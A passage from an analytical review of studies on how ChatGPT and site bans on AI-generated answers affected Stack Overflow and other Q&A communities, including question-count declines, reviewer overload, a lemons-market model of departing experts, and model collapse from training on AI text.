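The change after the bans is better evidence, because a detector's mistakes should not become rarer on the day a community announces a rule. But moderators were using detectors too, and Stack Exchange's public database omits the text of deleted posts. If moderators deleted whatever their tools flagged, a similar tool would flag fewer of the remaining answers, even if people had written some of the deleted ones. This may have happened, because the detectors that the company tested in 2023 flagged a lot of human writing as AI-generated.

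Removing AI answers can't account for the whole slowdown either. Outside science and technology, the number of quick accepted answers fell by about a fifth, as in the example above where 20 became 16. For the removal of AI text alone to cause that drop, AI would have had to write at least a fifth of those answers, but the detector flagged under 4% of answers overall. Even if it missed half of the AI answers, the true share would be under 8%. The rest of the slowdown must have other causes, such as harder questions, or answerers who stopped using a chatbot for part of the work, which a detector is less likely to flag.

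The best estimate for Stack Overflow comes from Philippe, the company's vice-president of community. In June 2023 he estimated that people posted 10 to 15 ChatGPT answers on a typical day, probably under 1% of the site's answers, and far more in earlier months. In the first days after ChatGPT's release there had been thousands. A low estimate suited the company in its dispute with the moderators, but the company did give them the underlying data. The ban is a plausible cause of the decline, because people in general had not yet lost interest in posting chatbot answers. On Quora and Naver Knowledge iN, the share of flagged answers was still climbing towards its peak in the summer of 2023.

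### Stack Overflow and r/AskProgramming

Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan studied the ban on Stack Overflow in *Unraveling the Impact*, published in *Information Systems Research*. They compared the site with r/AskProgramming, a subreddit where programmers ask one another for help. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on the subreddit, and they received more upvotes. The wording of the questions did not change noticeably. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

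Stack Overflow banned AI text five days after ChatGPT came out, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Comparing it with the subreddit corrects for this only if ChatGPT affected both places equally, and it seems not to have. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Burtch and colleagues in which ChatGPT's release reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit. This matches the case in the cooking example where the two sites would have moved apart without any ban, and the method attributes the whole gap to the rule.

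*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found that chatbots reduced both the number of new users on Q&A sites and the number who stayed, so a fall in first-time contributors after 5 December 2022 would be expected with or without a ban.

Departing users could also explain the changes in the answers, though less easily. If the people who stopped posting wrote short answers, the average answer would get longer without anybody changing how they write. Average upvotes can also rise because fewer answers compete for them, and votes measure approval more than accuracy. Ma and colleagues found longer answers after bans only outside science and technology, whereas Stack Overflow is a programming site.

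In *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, Shan and Qiu found that Stack Overflow users who took up ChatGPT posted more answers, and that these were shorter and easier to read, contrary to most reports that chatbot answers run long. The University of Florida's *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* reports that they posted almost 17% more answers a day, about 23% shorter. A ban that stopped this would leave a site with fewer and longer answers, which is what Borwankar and colleagues found. However, heavy use reduced output, and people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

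To check their results, Borwankar and colleagues ran an experiment in which 440 people responded to a described scenario. They found that people who cannot use AI work harder to show that they know the subject, which they call "compensatory knowledge signaling." This is the best evidence that a ban can change how people write, and not only who writes. But the experiment doesn't show that these people know more, and responding to a scenario is a weak substitute for answering a real person's question.

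### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Borwankar and colleagues also used Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The ban was unrelated to Stack Overflow's rules and came months after ChatGPT's release, which helps separate its effects from theirs. But unlike a site's ban on AI text, it also kept people from asking ChatGPT their questions, so some may have gone back to asking on forums. The Italian results can therefore support the idea that answerers write differently without AI, but they provide little evidence about whether a site's ban drives people away.

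Two other studies of the Italian ban show how much the length of the comparison matters. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. According to Bonabi and colleagues, they compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of users' work. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

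Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban over four months, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after it, among 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian users' productivity by 6.4%, and when it came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%. Access raised beginners' productivity most, which is nearly the reverse of the short study's result. They argue that a study of a few days is too short, because software work goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback.

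### Why the studies disagree

In contrast to Ma and colleagues, Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that bans in the Stack Exchange network reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers. Askers also marked fewer questions as resolved. Wang and Zheng attribute this to two side effects. People partly replaced the missing AI answers with human ones that were worse on average. Then, because answers were scarcer and worse, people asked fewer questions, and the drop was larger for good questions.

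| Study | Where the ban applied | Compared with | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 15 Stack Exchange communities | 85 similar communities without bans | Up, but only outside science and technology | No change per question, slower accepted answers |
| Borwankar and colleagues | Stack Overflow | r/AskProgramming | Down | Down, but longer and more upvoted |
| Wang and Zheng | Selected Stack Exchange communities | A modelled version of each without a ban | Down, and lower in quality | Down, and lower in quality |

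Subject matter accounts for much of the disagreement. According to Ma and colleagues, Stack Overflow dominates Wang and Zheng's data, while their own sample excludes it. Their estimate for science and technology communities is a rise of 6 log points, but the confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 24%. A modest decline on programming sites would be consistent with all three studies.

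Averaging adds to the difference, because Ma and colleagues give every community equal weight regardless of size. Suppose one giant site loses a tenth of its 20,000 weekly questions and fourteen small ones each gain two. The average community then grows by a large percentage, while the network loses almost 2,000 questions a week. The average is relevant to someone who runs a small language forum, but someone who runs the network needs the total.

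The comparison groups also differ. Reddit is a poor match for Stack Overflow, for the reason given above. Communities in the same network are a better match, but they are not independent, because many people use several. Someone who can no longer paste chatbot answers on one site may do it on another, which would make the bans look more effective than they are. Ma and colleagues' results held when one of their checks accounted for each community's exposure to other communities' bans, but that check could not track where individual users went.

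Wang and Zheng tried to avoid the parallel-trends assumption by using generalised synthetic control. This method estimates the trends that many sites share and how strongly each banning site followed them before its ban, then uses those estimates to predict what would have happened at the site without a ban. It can therefore account for a shock that affects a programming site more than a cooking site. But the method estimates each site's reaction from the weeks before its ban, and Stack Overflow banned AI text only five days after ChatGPT's release, which is too short a period to estimate how strongly its users would react over the following months.

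Ma and colleagues' data end in April 2023, before the two months that summer when moderators could hardly enforce the bans. Any study that counts those two months as time under a ban is measuring the effect of a weakly enforced one.

The move to chatbots is the hardest of these problems to solve, because it was under way on every site throughout the study periods. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence on Knowledge Seeking in Online Communities*, Quinn and Gutt found that ChatGPT's arrival cut questions on Stack Exchange mainly by driving away casual users, whose questions fell by about 18%. In *Impacts of generative AI on user contributions*, Li and Kim (2025) found that the total number of answers on a coding site rose after ChatGPT's release, but the number of high-quality answers fell, especially among the most engaged contributors. A ban introduced in the same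 weeks would appear to have caused these changes. For Stack Overflow, nobody has a convincing estimate of how the ban affected the number of questions, and the declines reported in two of the studies may be largely due to ChatGPT itself.

The evidence is better for small communities on non-technical subjects. Bans there probably led existing users to ask somewhat more questions, but also made answers slower. It makes sense that the extra questions came from existing users, since they are the ones who read announcements.

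### A ban with today's models

All of these results come from a time when the chatbot in question was usually GPT-3.5, and Ma and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to later models. If, as they propose, bans slow answers in subjects where AI is reliable, a ban today should slow them in more subjects, including science and technology, where the team found no slowdown in early 2023. They expected the gap between the two groups of subjects to narrow as models got better at reasoning. If bans also attract questions in subjects where AI is unreliable, they should now do so in fewer subjects.

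This argument holds only if askers still get something from a pasted chatbot answer. In early 2023, an asker might not have tried ChatGPT, so somebody who pasted in its answer was helping them. Askers now are much more likely to have tried it. Shin and Son found that the most viewed questions on Naver had moved away from simple requests for facts towards troubleshooting in a particular setting and people's own experience. A chatbot can't quickly replace an answer to "is this job worth the commute?" from somebody who has done the job. If the people who still post have usually asked a chatbot first, they lose little time when a site bans chatbot answers, and the ban may be exactly what they want. Nobody has measured which of these two effects is larger.

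Shin and Son think that better models weaken the case for banning AI answers outright, and that sites need more specific policies. Ma and colleagues suggest that sites label simple questions "open for AIGC" (AI-generated content) and complex or socially sensitive ones "human answer only". Whoever chooses the labels would need to know in advance which questions a chatbot can handle, and a question that looks simple may depend on a detail the asker left out. Askers could choose the labels themselves, since they know whether they have already tried a chatbot.

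New natural experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon, partly because few big platforms ban AI text outright. Stack Overflow was the only platform examined in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that prohibited AI-generated posts sitewide. But a site with labels like these could assign them at random to questions whose askers had no preference, then compare how long answers took to arrive and have experts check whether they were right. Because chance would decide which questions allowed AI, researchers wouldn't need to assume that two different communities would otherwise have followed the same trend. Answerers might still shift their effort from one kind of question to the other, which would exaggerate the difference between them, so the site would also have to track the total number of answers.

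## Site records since 2022: fewer questions, different questions, fewer newcomers

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month fell 99%, from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 969 in September 2026. Studies disagree about the effects of the bans on AI text, but all the effects they report are small next to that fall. Most of the loss seems to come from people taking their questions to chatbots, though the site had already been shrinking for eight years before ChatGPT.

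### The monthly count

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes these figures from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

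The tool counts only questions that nobody has deleted, so its count for any given month can fall over time. PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but a later search gave 1,175. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so the real decline is probably steeper than the table suggests.

The monthly question count fell by almost half between its peak and ChatGPT's release, or about 7% a year. At that rate, Stack Overflow would still have had about 82,000 questions in September 2026. By this rough estimate, the older causes account for about 27,000 of the 108,000 monthly questions lost since ChatGPT's release. The decline has also sped up, from about 7% a month in the first two years to about 15% a month in 2026. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in the company's annual survey, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back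 before we look forward* (2026).

In a Hacker News discussion that Cornelißen describes, many people blamed the early decline on the site's culture, in which experienced users closed questions quickly, marked them as duplicates and were harsh with beginners. Stack Overflow admitted in 2018 that the site was not very welcoming, and *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) lists a badge for new users among the company's attempts to change that. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* also cites competition from video and, from about 2020, from programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed.

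Strict moderation can't explain a sudden break in late 2022, because moderators did not become stricter then, apart from banning AI text. It may explain why people left so readily once they had an alternative. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared Stack Overflow with Reddit's developer communities and found that only Stack Overflow lost activity after ChatGPT's release. This may be because Reddit is more sociable, and a chatbot is a poor replacement for company.

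### The first six months

The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's effect comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two were Stack Exchange's mathematics sites, chosen because the free ChatGPT of early 2023 was bad at mathematics. The others were Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and the Russian-language Stack Overflow, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia.

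Relative to those sites, Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts (questions and answers together) on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and about 25% fewer by the end of April 2023. Its weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months. They had previously been falling by about 7,000 a year, a rate at which the same drop would have taken almost three years. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, an estimate barely distinguishable from chance.

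The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites must also have turned to ChatGPT. They did not extend the comparison past May 2023 because by then models were improving at mathematics, and Russian and Chinese users were getting models of their own, so the four sites no longer showed what Stack Overflow would have looked like without chatbots. Most of the decline came later, and this method cannot measure how much of it chatbots caused.

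In general, the more projects a programming language had on GitHub before ChatGPT, and so the more code was available to train a chatbot, the more its Stack Overflow posts fell (a correlation of −0.45). Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than posts about less common languages. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics cards, may even have increased as interest in AI grew.

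### Who stopped posting

Studies disagree about which users left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to comparison sites, posts fell by only 8% among first-time users, about 22% among users with one to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more than 100. Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp fall among new users, and Quinn and Gutt found that casual users accounted for most of the lost questions across Stack Exchange. Burtch's team built its comparison with synthetic controls, while del Rio-Chanona's used other live sites. If first-time posting was also falling on those sites, del Rio-Chanona's method would subtract that fall from the estimate.

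Part of the disagreement may come from confusing whether newcomers arrive with whether they stay. *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation* (Du, Li and colleagues, August 2026) separates the two in seven Stack Exchange communities from 2016 to 2025. It groups the communities by how easily someone can turn the subject's knowledge into something a machine can produce and a user can check, and measures how many newcomers were still active a year after arriving. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives the figures.

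| Communities | Active after a year, before generative AI | Active after a year, since | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | Nearly half |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | About a quarter |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | About a quarter |

Du and colleagues see larger losses where knowledge is easier to put into code. The losses do shrink across the three groups in percentage points, from 5.5 to 3.0 to 1.8, but proportionally the second and third groups are alike and only the first stands out. The first group is two sites about AI or subjects close to it, and their users probably took up chatbots earlier than cooks or travellers did. It is therefore hard to tell from the study whether the subject or the type of user made the difference.

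The share of askers who were first-timers fell by about the same amount in all three groups, but the groups differed in how many people came back. This fits the pattern on Stack Overflow, where first-time posts declined less than posts by people who had already posted a few times. People may be asking one question there and taking the next to a chatbot.

Regulars on the two AI-related sites were about as likely to stay after generative AI arrived as before. Before its arrival, 57.7% of users with ten or more recorded contributions were still active a year later, compared with 54.1% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. The number of regulars still fell because too few newcomers replaced those who left. On Data Science, the connected core of people answering one another shrank from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024, and part of that drop happened before ChatGPT.

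On Stack Overflow, the people who had mostly answered questions stayed but answered less. Kim and colleagues found that they asked about as many questions as before, but their answers per person dropped immediately and then kept falling. The share of their answers that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. They suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people see it.

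### Harder questions, and fewer of them

The questions changed too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sampled 30 Python questions a day from late 2020 to late 2025 and had an AI model sort all 54,600 by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, basic questions averaged 33% of the total, and three years after its release they were about 7%. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The code people posted also became more complex. Its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths a program can take, was steady during the year before ChatGPT and has climbed since.

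Advanced questions have become a larger share of a much smaller total, but there are still fewer of them. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions on Stack Overflow fell 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, while basic questions fell 99%, from about 36,600 to about 280.

Han and colleagues also compared the fifth of topics that were most common before ChatGPT with the fifth that were rarest. The common topics, such as loops and text matching, lost share, while the rare ones, such as testing tools and specialised databases, gained it. The same analysis for 2019 to 2022 showed no such shift, so ordinary drift is an unlikely cause. Among 30 programming languages, the most widely used changed most.

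Their further claim, that the loss of basic questions is almost entirely in well-covered subjects, is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points for common tags (the subject labels that users attach to questions) and by 0.11 for rare ones. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Rare tags make up only about 0.2% of all tags attached, so any estimate for them is noisy. Basic questions may have been disappearing from obscure subjects just as fast.

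*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* found the start of this shift by comparing the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier, using 2.6 million questions and 3.4 million answers. Six months after the release, questions were longer by 6% of a standard deviation and answers by 5%. Python code examples were longer by 21% of a standard deviation, and Java questions were harder by 11%. These changes are small. If question length had a standard deviation of 150 words, for example, 6% would be nine words. The large shift that Han and colleagues measured came over the following two and a half years.

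AI text may explain some of the apparent rise in difficulty. People who ask a chatbot first may paste its failed code into their question, or have it write the question for them, so a simple problem comes with long and complicated code. Han and colleagues treat what remains on the site as a proxy for human writing because Stack Overflow bans AI text, but they acknowledge that enforcement is imperfect. If more askers included chatbot code each year, both of their measures could rise without the underlying problems getting harder. Changes in topic would be less affected, since the subject of a question stays the same whoever writes the code.

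### What happened to scores

Post scores barely changed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classed a post as good if its score was above zero five weeks after posting, and bad if it was below zero. The share of bad questions stayed level, the share of good questions rose briefly, and the shares for answers did not change. Their difference-in-differences analysis also showed no effect of ChatGPT on upvotes or downvotes per post. They concluded that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as bad ones.

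Votes don't measure difficulty, so that doesn't necessarily contradict the disappearance of easy questions. A basic question that thousands of people share can collect far more votes than a hard one that few people have.

Steady scores are poor evidence that AI answers did the site little harm. Moderators deleted many of the AI answers they recognised, and readers miss a good share of the errors in the rest. The score data also end in May 2023. Kim and colleagues, whose records run to November 2023, did not use votes because their data gave only running totals, not changes over time.

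### How much AI posts can explain

Undisclosed AI text could shrink a site if poor answers discouraged people from asking questions or if removing those answers wore people out. The site records contain little evidence that this caused much of Stack Overflow's decline.

There were too few AI-written answers to explain the decline in posting. By June 2023, when the company estimated that AI probably wrote under 1% of answers, posting had already fallen by a quarter relative to the comparison sites. AI answers were far more common in the first weeks, but the decline in posting was gradual and grew as those answers became rarer. Most of the 99% fall in questions came later, while the ban stayed in place.

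Reddit has no site-wide ban on AI text, and its top-level posts include a good deal of it, but its developer communities did not lose activity when Stack Overflow did. AI posts alone evidently don't make a forum less active, though the comparison covers only the first few months and most measurements of AI text on Reddit are from later.

The questions that disappeared were about common subjects and popular languages, where a chatbot's answer is most likely to be good enough. This also suggests that people were asking chatbots instead. If bad pasted answers had driven askers away, the decline should have been largest in obscure subjects, where chatbots make more mistakes. This is weak evidence at best, because people may also paste more chatbot answers in popular subjects.

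Users report the same change. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of more than 30,000 people, 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visit more often, to check where an AI answer came from. When they need an answer, 70% ask an AI (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). The survey probably understates the losses, since people who have given up on Stack Overflow are less likely to answer it.

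AI posts can hide part of the decline, because each one adds to the count. If posting fell by 25% and AI wrote 5% of the remaining posts, human posting would have fallen by 29%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make this point about their own estimate. Shan and Qiu found that Stack Overflow users who took up ChatGPT posted more answers, which would also hide part of the decline.

The clearest sign of harm from AI text in these records is a drop in how often askers accepted answers from users who had mostly asked questions before and whose writing became more like ChatGPT's. Kim and colleagues found that neither a move to harder or abandoned questions nor more competing answers explained the drop. The remaining explanations are that the answers got worse or that askers had come to prefer established users. But the users whose acceptance fell were 1.2% of all users, too few to have changed the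 site's totals much.

### Records that would separate the two causes

Stack Exchange has some of the data needed to work out whether users left because they switched to chatbots or because of AI posts on its sites. Its public files omit the text of deleted posts, but staff could count the answers that moderators removed as AI-generated, by subject and week. They could then fairly compare subjects where chatbots perform equally well but people pasted different amounts of AI text. If askers left faster in the subjects with more pasted answers, AI posts would be part of the cause.

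Individual users' histories would be better evidence still. The company could take newcomers who asked their first question in the same week about the same subject, and compare how many returned after a first reply that a moderator later removed as AI-generated with how many returned after a first reply from a person. The gap would measure the harm directly, but AI answers that nobody caught would be counted as human, making the gap look smaller than it is. Newcomers who ask unclear questions might also get more AI answers and be less likely to return anyway, so the comparison would need to match questions by clarity as well as subject.

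Chatbot outages would isolate the other cause, people asking a chatbot instead of the site. If ChatGPT stops working for an afternoon and questions on Stack Overflow jump within the hour, the extra askers are people who would normally have used the chatbot. Pasted answers would also drop that afternoon, but newcomers could hardly notice and respond so quickly. Stack Overflow now gets fewer than 40 questions a day, too few for an outage to show much, so the records from 2023 and 2024 are better to search.

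Surveys of people who have left would help explain why they did. The surveys would have to reach former users outside the site and include questions about pasted answers and unfriendly moderation as well as chatbots.

### Whether fewer, harder questions are a loss

On 29 October 2026, the day after the count of under 1,000 questions reached Hacker News, the company published "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the extract on Slashdot, the company's senior vice-president of community argues that critics confuse "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of the knowledge. According to the post, developers still see the site's answers through AI assistants and coding tools, and they report asking more advanced questions. The post also describes the public site as only one part of a company that now sells knowledge systems to businesses. The chief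 executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead", though many developers in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* regard the site as an archive.

There is a good case that the missing questions don't matter much. Stack Overflow has explained Python loops many times, so another beginner's question about them adds nothing to its collection of answers. A chatbot answers that beginner in seconds, whereas Stack Overflow may close the question as a duplicate. Volunteers then have more time for problems that chatbots can't solve.

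The records support only part of this. By one estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite, duplicates were only about 3% of posts, so most of the lost questions were not repeats by the site's own standards. The remaining askers don't seem to get faster help either. In the seven communities Du and colleagues studied, the median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in every group after generative AI arrived. Harder questions may account for some of the delay, but regulars answering less often would also lengthen the wait.

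The company's argument also concerns answers that already exist, so it works well for old subjects, where nearly all the questions have been answered, and badly for new ones, because a tool released last month raises basic questions that nobody has answered. In Han and colleagues' data, questions tagged with OpenAI's API rose from 0.008% of the total before ChatGPT to 0.150% afterwards, so people still ask about new subjects there. But the site gets 969 questions a month in which to cover every new tool and every new version of an old one.

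## Theories of harm: overloaded reviewers, departing experts and feedback into AI systems

AI posts contributed little to the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, but they could damage a site without shrinking it. Wrong answers may stay up because volunteers have no time to check them. Experts may stop writing careful answers if readers can't tell them from pasted AI answers. Errors may also spread beyond the site, because AI developers use forum posts to train models and chatbots quote those posts. A small numerical model of each process shows what has to be true for the harm to occur.

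### More answers than volunteers can check

Suppose a site receives 1,000 answers a day and its volunteers can check 1,200. If users start pasting in another 400 a day from chatbots, the volunteers fall 200 behind every day and have a backlog of 6,000 after a month. If they check answers in order, a new one then waits five days. On Stack Exchange in early 2023, the average accepted answer arrived within eight hours, so many askers would have used a wrong answer long before anyone checked it.

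The model assumes that volunteers check everything, spend the same time on each answer and never quit. Relaxing the last two assumptions increases the backlog. If an AI answer takes twice as long to check as a human one, the 400 AI answers take as long as 800 human ones, and the volunteers fall behind by the equivalent of 600 human answers a day. If the backlog then drives away a tenth of the volunteers, the daily shortfall grows to 720. But under the original assumptions, there would be no backlog with only 200 AI answers a day.

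More accurate chatbots make the review queue less harmful but don't shorten it, because every answer still needs checking. Suppose a site receives 1,000 human answers and 400 AI answers a day, 10% of the human answers are wrong, and volunteers check a random 1,200 of the 1,400. If half of the AI answers are wrong, the site receives 300 wrong answers a day and about 43 get past the volunteers. If only 10% of the AI answers are wrong, about 20 get past.

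AI can also help with the checking. A tool that let volunteers work a sixth faster would raise their capacity to 1,400 answers a day and remove the backlog. A site that bans AI text could instead run a detector first. If the detector caught 90% of the AI answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones, it would remove 370 answers a day, including ten that people had written themselves, and leave 1,030, which the volunteers could handle.

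Stack Overflow's first days with ChatGPT fit the overload model. By June 2023, though, people were posting too few ChatGPT answers to overload reviewers, by the company's estimate. The number of new questions has since fallen by more than half, so there is less to check, although volunteers may be checking less too. Overload is now more likely on forums that are still busy and have few members who can judge an answer, such as r/AskHistorians. No site appears to have published how many answers its volunteers check in a day, which is the most important figure for the model.

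### Why careful answerers might leave

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how hidden quality can ruin a market, taking used cars as his example. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

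Readers reward people who write forum answers with votes, thanks and reputation rather than money. If readers can't distinguish careful answers from text produced with little effort, they may value both less, which would give careful writers less reason to stay.

Suppose 100 experts each write one careful answer a week, and readers who recognise such an answer give it 10 points of appreciation. The effort of writing, measured in the same points, ranges evenly across the experts from almost 0 to nearly 10, and each expert keeps writing as long as the appreciation covers the effort. At first all 100 stay. Then chatbot users add 100 pasted answers a week, each worth 2 points. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart, so they give every answer the average, 6 points, and the 40 experts whose effort exceeds 6 points stop writing. The remaining 160 answers average 5 points, so ten more experts stop.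 The decline ends with about 45 experts still writing.

The result depends on the number and quality of pasted answers. With 25 pasted answers a week instead of 100, about 81 experts would stay. With 100 pasted answers worth 8 points each, nearly as good as the experts' own, about 89 would stay.

Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and licences as ways that markets cope with hidden quality, and forums have similar ones. A username with ten years of good answers works like a brand, and r/AskDocs checks doctors' credentials. Programmers can run code before they upvote it. The model therefore applies best when an unknown writer gives an answer that readers can't test, such as one about history or law. It also assumes that experts write for appreciation, but some write because they enjoy it or want to keep a record for themselves.

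Some of the evidence fits this theory. Readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when they believed that AI had written some of the profiles, and votes on Reddit mostly did not differ between AI and human comments. On Stack Overflow, people who had mostly answered questions began to answer less. But askers accepted a slightly larger share of their answers than before, whereas the theory predicts that their answers would be appreciated less. Average votes per post barely changed. These experts may have answered less because the site had fewer questions and fewer readers.

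Askers don't seem to have left advice forums either. Ibrahim and Zaki found no decline in posts to Reddit's advice communities after ChatGPT's release, relative to hobby communities of similar size. They also checked whether AI posts could have hidden a loss of human ones. The AI share would have had to rise 5.1 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies reported for Reddit. It rose by much less. The largest fall they found, 18% in communities for casual curiosity, matched a trend from before ChatGPT. The lemons theory is mainly about people who answer, though, and post counts don't show whether the best of them left.

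The theory would have much stronger support if answers known to be written by people got fewer votes per view as AI text became more common around them. If experts are leaving only because chatbots have taken their audience, total votes should fall but votes per view should hold steady. Under the theory, the most careful writers should also leave first, and leave faster in subjects where readers can't test an answer. A site could test this by verifying that a group of experts write their own answers and giving a random half of them a badge. If hidden quality is the problem, the badge holders should get more votes and stay longer than the other half. The badges might also make readers trust the other experts less, which would widen the gap, so the site would need to compare both halves with their earlier records.

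### Training on AI text

AI developers license forum posts or collect them from the public web, so pasted chatbot answers can end up in the training data of later models. If this happens repeatedly, the models' output may become less varied and less accurate, an effect researchers call model collapse.

A bell curve shows how. Suppose people's answers to some question vary along a scale, and their spread follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. A simple "model" learns the curve by taking 100 of the answers and calculating their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. It then generates 100 answers of its own, the next model learns from those, and so on. The 100 samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true centre, so each fitted curve is on average a little too narrow:

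expected variance after *g* generations = 0.99^*g* × original variance

The expected variance falls by 1% per generation, so after 100 generations it is about 37% of the original. If the variance fell to that level and the centre did not move, the share of answers at least two original standard deviations from the centre would drop from about 1 in 22 to about 1 in 1,000. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 generations.

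Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the expected 1% loss, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, with a fixed sample size, the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Random rises and falls multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the variance 1% lower. The expected variance stays level only because a few runs end up with very wide curves.

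Fitting is never perfect in practice, and the errors speed up the process. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulated the bell curve with accurate and noisy estimates, and the tails disappeared much sooner with the noisy ones. On a Q&A site, the tails are the unusual problems and minority opinions, where people most need other people's answers.

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models as well. They trained a small Meta model with 125 million parameters further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Training on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34, but training on generated text raised it again by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than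 100" languages. When the team mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, perplexity rose only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

Most of these experiments discard the old data at each generation, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then trained each new generation either on the previous model's stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. Errors rose with each generation when the researchers replaced the old stories, and stayed level or fell when they kept them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset more than the value of human writing.

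They also explained the difference with a simplified model. If each generation replaces the data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so 100 generations add 100 times as much as one. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The error grows at a rate between these two if developers discard the original data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time, in proportion to *i*. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but reaches only about 5.2 after 100 generations.

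*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found that growing the synthetic dataset slightly faster than linearly is enough to avoid collapse in some simple statistical models. This fits the arithmetic, because the sum of 1/*i* grows without limit but the sum of 1/*i*^1.1 does not.

In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, keeping the original data didn't stop errors from rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two results are compatible because an error can stay below a fixed limit without ever getting smaller. The same review cites an argument that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, which explains some of their disagreement about whether it is inevitable.

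Earlier analyses also follow a single chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) instead treats the problem as an epidemic, in which thousands of models learn from shared collections of text and add to them. A chatbot's answer on Reddit may then affect models from several companies, not only the next version of that chatbot.

There is little sign so far that training on AI text has made released models worse. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI text by August 2026, and models became more accurate as that share grew. Greater accuracy doesn't rule out a loss of variety, and *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on creative AI, calls the published evidence on recent models "mixed". Developers can also filter AI text out of their training data, but this is harder when sites neither label it nor enforce a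 ban on it.

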